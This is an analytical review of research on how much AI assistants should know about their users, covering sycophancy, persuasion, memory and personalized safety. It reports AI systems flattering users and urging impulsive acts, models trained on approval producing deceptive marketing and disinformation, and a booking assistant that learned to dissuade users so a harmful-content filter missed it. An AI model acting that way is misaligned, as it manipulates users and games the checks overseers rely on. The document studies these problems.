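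A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, citing the company's account, reports that the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal.

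Approval from an audience can have the same effect as approval from individuals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Ratings by real users may also reward the wrong things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower users, for instance by weakening their control over their own beliefs and decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to conversations in general. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

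Approval isn't the only source of such habits. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before training on preferences, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterwards. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A developer who stopped using ratings would therefore still have a sycophantic model. But these models learned from fixed collections of preferences, not from repeated rounds of users' reactions to their own answers, so the results don't show that heavy training on thumbs-up ratings is safe.

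People's preference for agreeable answers also varies. In the public votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, it was about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low, but in Anthropic's data it was much weaker when the stakes were high.

The influence of an assistant that cannot predict its user therefore lacks an aim only if training didn't supply one. When developers train an assistant on approval, its influence is aimed at approval, whatever it knows about its user. Limiting its model of the user then prevents only the approval-seeking that depends on telling users apart.

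### Careless influence and hidden influence

Whether an assistant that cannot predict its user can still manipulate them depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree on the definition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this tradition as holding that the weaknesses may lie in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions, and that detailed profiles make them easier to exploit in ways the person can't easily notice or contest.

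On this view, an assistant that knows less about the accountant loses its most personal means of manipulating her. If it doesn't know about her regret, it can't use that regret against her. It can still exploit weaknesses that most people share, such as giving more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, and she still can't see why it chose one opening over another.

In *(Online) manipulation: Sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022), Michael Klenk faults manipulators for being careless about whether their influence reveals reasons to the person they influence. They use what works, and if it also shows her a good reason, that is a coincidence. By this account, a salesman who openly wears a customer down can be manipulative even though he hides nothing.

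If Klenk is right that manipulation is influence without concern for whether it gives people good reasons, preventing an assistant from predicting its user may make manipulation worse. An assistant that opens with the cost of staying because such openings did well in training is indifferent to whether that cost is a good reason for the user. It may need to know that her father is ill to show her the reasons that bear on her decision. A developer who prevents an assistant from predicting its effects and then takes no interest in them also looks careless.

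But caring about someone's reasons doesn't always require predicting her reactions. A blind assistant can check that what it says is true, give the main considerations on both sides, and ask her what else matters. An informed assistant can be careless too, if it uses what it knows about her to find the answer she will like best. So Klenk's view gives a reason to object to some blind assistants and some informed ones. It counts most strongly against limits that remove facts about a user's circumstances and leave the assistant no way to ask for them.

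Akbulut and colleagues cite both works when they define manipulation, but their own definition requires that the influence deliberately bypass someone's reasoning. Under that definition, a blind assistant usually wouldn't be manipulating the accountant, because it isn't trying to do anything to her. But that wouldn't improve her decision, and it matters more to her whether the answer gave her good reasons than whether it counts as manipulation.

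### One model to predict and another to write

A possible compromise is to keep the prediction but withhold it from the model that writes the answers, so that this model can't use it to steer the user. One model, the writer, would draft an answer without the accountant's profile. Another, the checker, would have the profile and estimate how much the draft would influence her. If the effect looked too large, the checker would reject the draft and the writer would try again.

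Shen and colleagues tested how well models can predict changes in people's beliefs. They used Puppet, a collection of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign, and in some it had a profile of the person. Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating.

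The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Typical errors, measured in a way that counts large misses more heavily, were 20 to 22 points. That is not much better than always guessing the average change, which would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes.

The models' average errors were much smaller, under 3 points in either direction. A checker like this could not reliably predict how one answer would affect the accountant, but it might estimate the average effect of a kind of answer on many people, because most of the individual errors would cancel out.

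Profiles containing people's demographic details and personality scores hardly helped. One model's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, and the others barely changed. A checker might therefore do nearly as well without a profile, which would remove one way for personal facts to reach the writer. Programs that look for manipulative language would be a poor substitute for prediction. Shen and colleagues tried several, and most of the programs' scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

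All four models are well behind today's best, which may predict better. But a checker's task is harder than the one in Puppet, because it would have to judge a draft before the user replied and compare it with drafts the user would never see. The models also did worst where GPT-4o had a profile and a benign aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suspect that subtle influence is harder to predict than obvious influence, and a checker would most need to catch the subtle kind.

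Even an accurate checker could bring back the steering that the separation was meant to prevent. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same two parts, but had the second model pick the most persuasive of the first model's drafts. A rule that limits influence in only one direction will also steer the user, even though the writer knows nothing about her. Suppose the writer uses the three answers about the job equally often, so that the accountant's chance of accepting is 50% on average. A checker that blocks answers expected to raise her chance by more than ten points, but ignores those that lower it, will remove the answer about the cost of staying, and her average chance will fall to 40%. A rule that blocks large effects in both directions will leave only the table, and it depends on someone's judgment that the table is neutral.

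Information can also leak from the checker to the writer, most directly through an explanation. If the checker returns a draft with the comment that it plays on the user's guilt about her father, the comment reveals that guilt to the writer. The MindGames results suggest that this kind of leak would matter most, because o3 was bad at discovering the rational program's preferences but very good at using them once it was given them. A refusal without an explanation reveals less, but after several refusals in one conversation, the writer could infer what the checker is screening for from which drafts passed.

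Training is a slower route. If developers train the writer on the checker's verdicts, it will learn what passes, and the checker will stop being an independent test, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared for human reviewers. The writer may also learn which user remarks go with which verdicts, and so build its own model of the user. Williams and colleagues saw a related problem when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in such weather, and the filter did not remove these conversations.

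A developer could close most of these routes by limiting the checker to yes or no, allowing one new draft, and never training the writer on the verdicts. A stricter version would send the writer nothing. The checker would record its estimates for the people who review the assistant, who would look for habits that push many users the same way. This wouldn't stop a bad answer from reaching the accountant, but it would use the predictions for averages over many users, where the Puppet results suggest they are most reliable.

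## What helpfulness the limits give up

Limiting what an assistant knows about its users makes it less helpful to them. It can't adapt recipes to a user's allergy, or advice about borrowing to her debts, if it doesn't know about them. If it has no memory, a user working on a long project must keep explaining what she has already decided. The assistant may also pitch its explanations at the wrong level, misread a vague request or fail to notice that she is in danger.

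The largest losses researchers have measured are in the safety of advice for people in difficult circumstances. But in two large experiments, users did not prefer an assistant that had memory or a written profile.

### Facts that change the right answer

Fasting is fairly safe for a healthy adult but risky for someone with an ulcer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences between users affect the safety of an AI's answers. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that revealed nothing about the person asking. Another language model graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for clients of low, medium and high vulnerability invented by professionals in those fields.

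The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and 5 or 6 for low-vulnerability clients. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

Users could mention the relevant facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores for a generic user. Poor choice of facts does not explain the remaining gap, because the five facts ordinary users said they would most likely mention were mostly the ones professionals thought most relevant (an average overlap of 4.5 out of five for health and 3.75 for finance).

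No experts checked the grades, and a client with several serious problems may be at risk whatever the assistant answers. The experiment therefore shows that generic advice is riskier for these clients, but not how much of that risk giving the assistant a full profile would remove.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar gap in real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One language model collected lasting facts about each user's health and circumstances from their earlier conversations. Another graded the risk of 5,657 health conversations with and without those facts. Adding the facts raised the share graded high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, for example from 29.3% to 44.4% in India. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk were then graded high-risk for the person asking.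 Conversations about fitness and lifestyle, which had seemed among the safest, had the largest increase, at 26 to 30 points.

However, in the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already told ChatGPT about the ulcer, the surgery or the suicidal thoughts, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to what it knew but did not add warnings or send the user to a doctor. Some of the conversations date from before ChatGPT had memory, so it could not always have used what users said in earlier ones, but it did not need memory to use what they said in the same conversation.

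How much helpfulness is lost by withholding a fact depends on whether the model would have used it. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), even the best model given a profile of the user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 32.2% on safety for that user. Newer models vary widely. On 100 questions that called for a stored memory, Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use the memories fully in 2% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 59%, so Claude's users would lose far more if memories were deleted. Filtering memories gives up less helpfulness than deleting them. When a second model chose which memories to pass on, the average failure rate on these questions rose from 19% to 27%.

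### Noticing that a user is vulnerable

Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may be calmly weighing a decision or thinking about suicide. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 14,000 scenarios of this kind about health, money, careers, relationships and other parts of life, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Each scenario included a profile of up to ten facts about the user, such as age, economic situation, mental health and current emotion. Six models answered every question with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which always saw the profile, graded the answers from 1 to 5.

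The average score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. Wu and colleagues report this as a 43.2% gain, which matches the averages apart from rounding. But a percentage makes the gain look larger than it is, because the lowest possible score is 1. The rise of 1.21 points is about 30% of the range of possible scores.

The grading also favours answers written with the profile. Each score averages three ratings: sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. An answer written without the profile can fit those circumstances only by chance. Some of the gain therefore comes from the way the test is scored, although GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with human ones in a sample of 350 cases.

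Wu and colleagues also tested an assistant that started without a profile and asked for the information it needed. One part of the system chose the questions, and another decided when the assistant had enough to answer. With an average of 2.7 questions, the safety score rose from 2.86 to 3.77, about three quarters of the gain from a full profile. Most of the improvement came from waiting to answer until the assistant had enough information, and less came from choosing better questions.

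This is encouraging for limits on memory, because an assistant that forgets everything between conversations can still ask questions. But the scenarios were written in advance, and real people may not want to tell a program that they have harmed themselves. Someone in a crisis may also stop answering before the third question.

### Long projects, explanations and vague requests

Memory may help most with work that lasts for weeks, but tests show that it can also make models perform much worse. In *MemTrapBench* (2026), models scored 92.3% on a set of tasks without memory, 94.4% with relevant, harmless memory, and 31.1% with memory that contained material designed to mislead them. Even a quarter of the misleading history reduced the score to 36.0%. Because the models already did well without memory, the two-point gain is weak evidence of how much memory helps with projects that depend on earlier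 decisions.

Other tests found that AI agents often fail to use what they have stored, or use it after it has gone out of date. In the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the correct current fact in 55 cases, and the agent ignored it in 25 of them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which tested memory over weeks to months, found that models relied substantially on outdated information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than with no memory.

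Deleting old or doubtful notes may therefore reduce the assistant's helpfulness only a little, and sometimes improve it. Switching memory off entirely reduces it more, because the user must then repeat every earlier decision. A company can avoid much of this loss without keeping a detailed user model. If the accountant spends a month building a budget with the assistant, it needs the figures, the deadlines and her choices, but not a record of which arguments she finds hard to resist.

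The right level of explanation also depends on the user. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared pairs of models from the point of view of beginners, intermediate users and experts, mostly using language models as judges. On the original questions, experts mostly preferred GPT-5.1, while beginners and intermediate users tended to favour older or weaker models. GPT-5.1 won much more often after the researchers rewrote the questions to suit each type of user. This suggests that beginners lose more than experts when an assistant doesn't know who it is talking to. But the improvement came from changing the question, so a user could get some of it by adding a sentence about what she already knows.

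There is little evidence about vague requests. In a small study reported in *Beyond ChatBots* (2023), a participant planning a trip hated having to remember what to tell the system, and pointed out that a travel agent knows what to ask. Asking works well for a holiday but would be tiresome for small matters. At the rate of 2.7 questions per request, someone who made 20 requests a day would face 54 questions. Storing a preference for aisle seats, for example, saves the user trouble and gives the assistant little power to steer them.

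### What users like and what serves them

A company can easily ask whether users like personalized answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people chose each version's first answer as the best of the four.

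| Version | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to this person's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Model with a description of this person in its input | 17.7% |

The model with a description of the user did worse than the ordinary model, mainly because its answers were shorter. After full conversations, people rated the model whose training was adapted to them only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on everyone's ratings. By this measure, an assistant can know almost nothing about the individual and still be almost as popular. But the models were small by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of a description.

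A smaller experiment, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), was more favourable to personalization. A system learned the tastes of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each, and the volunteers then preferred its answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones in 67% of comparisons. The experiment didn't include a version trained on what the volunteers liked as a group, so some of the gain may have come from tastes they shared.

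People's ratings are also an unreliable guide to what is good for them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. They also rated specific, concrete answers higher, and this link was about twice as strong, so the ratings favoured a useful quality as well as a harmful one. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) warns that personalization can raise satisfaction while making factual answers less accurate.

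First impressions can mislead too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some versions of the AI to be warm and seek a relationship with the user, and others to avoid one. On a 100-point scale, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

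Some participants in this trial had an AI that remembered their earlier conversations. They noticed, rating its apparent memory of them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among participants whose AI had no memory. But they did not find it more helpful, likeable or engaging, and their wellbeing was no better. They did see it as slightly more like a friend and were more inclined to think that AI seems conscious. The conversations lasted five to ten minutes and were about personal feelings or government policy, so the trial does not show how much memory helps on a long project. It also did not measure whether advice suited the person, the area where the health studies found the greatest losses.

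Users find some methods of personalization more acceptable than others. In the 2026 experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the acceptability of six methods. Those based on what users deliberately tell or show the system averaged 74.2 out of 100. Those that draw on demographics, past chats, psychological traits or bodily signals averaged 52.5, with psychological traits and bodily signals rated lowest. Limiting inferences about what influences a person would therefore remove something many users do not want.

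### A loan for someone already in debt

Shah argued that a useful system needs some information about what people want. One way to limit an assistant without making it useless is to let it keep the facts that change the correct answer and drop those that only predict how the user will react.

A delivery driver's car has broken down. A lender offers him a $6,000 loan to replace it, repayable over three years at 15% interest, and he asks an assistant whether to accept. He takes home $2,600 a month. He spends $1,900 of that on rent, food and other essentials and $650 on existing debts, which leaves him $50.

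With no user model, the assistant can work out that the loan would cost about $208 a month and nearly $1,500 in interest, and it can suggest that the driver compare other offers and borrow only if he can spare the money. That is sound advice, and it is enough for someone with $500 left over each month. But the driver still has to notice that he can't afford the loan, and he may be too worried about work to do the arithmetic. A careful assistant would ask about his income and debts before recommending anything.

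If the assistant has only the facts the task needs, it can still tell him he would be $158 short every month. It would advise him against the loan and suggest a repair, a cheaper car, or a free debt adviser who could help him negotiate lower payments.

Now suppose the assistant also has a full profile showing that he once borrowed at a ruinous rate the day a debt collector threatened to sue him, and that he responds quickly to deadlines. An assistant that earns a commission from the lender could start by telling him, perhaps truthfully, that the offer ends on Friday, then remind him that he can't work without a car. An assistant that wants to protect him could frighten him out of the loan with a vivid account of a court summons. Its recommendation would be the same as before, and the profile would only help it pressure him.

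The proposal works so far, because the assistant can give the driver good advice without knowing how he reacts to fear and urgency. But a friend who knew about the earlier loan would also tell him not to sign anything on the day he receives an offer, and that may be the most valuable advice he could get. His habit of borrowing in a panic changes what he should be told, and it is also what a dishonest lender would most like to know about him.

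Other facts about him are similar:

| Fact about the driver | Changes the right answer? | Helps to steer him? |
|---|---|---|
| His union offers members interest-free loans | Yes, he has a cheaper option | Hardly |
| He has $50 left each month | Yes, he can't afford the loan | Yes, he probably fears losing work |
| He borrows in haste when threatened | Yes, he should wait before signing | Yes, strongly |
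| He doesn't understand how interest adds up | Yes, he needs a fuller explanation | Yes, he may overlook the total cost |
| He agrees more readily after praise | No | Yes |

Only the first and last facts are easy to sort. The proposal drops a fact if its only use is to predict reactions, so it would keep the three in the middle. An assistant could still use those three to steer him, particularly because anyone with general knowledge of people could guess that a driver with $50 to spare is afraid of being without a car.

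The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that such overlaps are common. When they gave models one fact about the user at a time, the average safety score rose from 3.12 with no facts to 3.97 with the user's mental health, 3.90 with their current emotion and 3.83 with any history of self-harm. Economic situation raised it only to 3.50, and gender to 3.33. The three most useful facts would probably also help an assistant predict how someone will respond to fear, guilt or reassurance. Part of their advantage may come from the grading, since an assistant that knows a user is distressed can easily earn points for empathy. But an assistant needs to know about a history of self-harm to answer some questions safely.

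When a fact could help the assistant both serve a user and steer him, a company could store the precaution and leave out the reason for it. The driver's notes would read "suggest waiting a day before signing a loan", without mentioning the debt collector. The assistant could guess that he had once signed something in haste, but it wouldn't know what kind of threat had worked. Alternatively, the assistant could give the same advice to every borrower. People who never borrow in a panic would have to read one unnecessary sentence, but the company wouldn't need to store anything about the driver's fears.

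Whether the assistant should use a fact also depends on the question. His debts matter to a question about the loan but not to one about a film, so a gate that decides for each question can do better than one that sorts facts once, when the assistant stores them.

### Who bears the cost

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares a personalized model to a tailored suit. An off-the-shelf suit may fit someone of average build quite well. Generic advice is similar, and in tests by Kempermann and colleagues it was at least as safe for people of low vulnerability as for the generic user. Safety scores fell by two points for people with several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and nobody to help them.

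An average can hide a large loss of helpfulness for a few users. Suppose 95 of every 100 users lose nothing from a limit and the other five lose two points on a seven-point helpfulness scale. The average falls by only 0.1, so a company that looked only at the average might conclude that the limit did not reduce helpfulness. It would need to check the users with the greatest needs separately.

In the donated conversations, people aged 36 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 25 to have an apparently safe answer turn out to be high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to older users having disclosed more chronic conditions, medication and distress. They add that bad advice does the most harm where doctors are hard to reach.

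These people also have the most to lose from being steered. A lender gains more from knowing that a borrower is desperate than from knowing that he is comfortable. Removing every limit would give the driver better advice only if the assistant and whoever pays for it were acting in his interest.

Companies could let users decide how much an assistant knows about them. Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the law should set the outer bounds of personalization, companies should set narrower ones, and users should choose within them. They would leave choices about style, reading level and memory to the user, since these pose few risks to others. A private person could then turn memory off and someone managing a complicated illness could keep it on, which seems better than imposing one setting on both.

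Letting users choose what the assistant knows can also burden some of them more than others. Kirk and colleagues warn that minority communities may have to do more work to adapt the standard product to their needs. Someone with little time, poor eyesight or limited English may leave every setting as it was, so the company in effect chooses for them. The usual switch for memory is also too crude, because the driver can't let the assistant remember his debts without also letting it remember his fears.

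People also have to choose before they know what they will need. Someone may turn memory off while healthy, then ask about painkillers two years later, after a diagnosis they mentioned only in a deleted conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's own device, expire, or remain under the user's control. These would reduce the surveillance that protective profiles require, but an expiry date could also delete the record of an allergy the user still has.

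It is more practical for the assistant to ask for a fact when it matters. It could ask the driver what he already owes, explain that it needs the figure to tell whether he can afford the repayments, and let him decide whether it should remember the answer. This fits what users say they find acceptable, and they don't have to decide in advance about every possible question. It works less well for someone who is too ashamed to answer or doesn't recognize the danger. It also gives no say to other people the advice affects. In one of the donated conversations, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.
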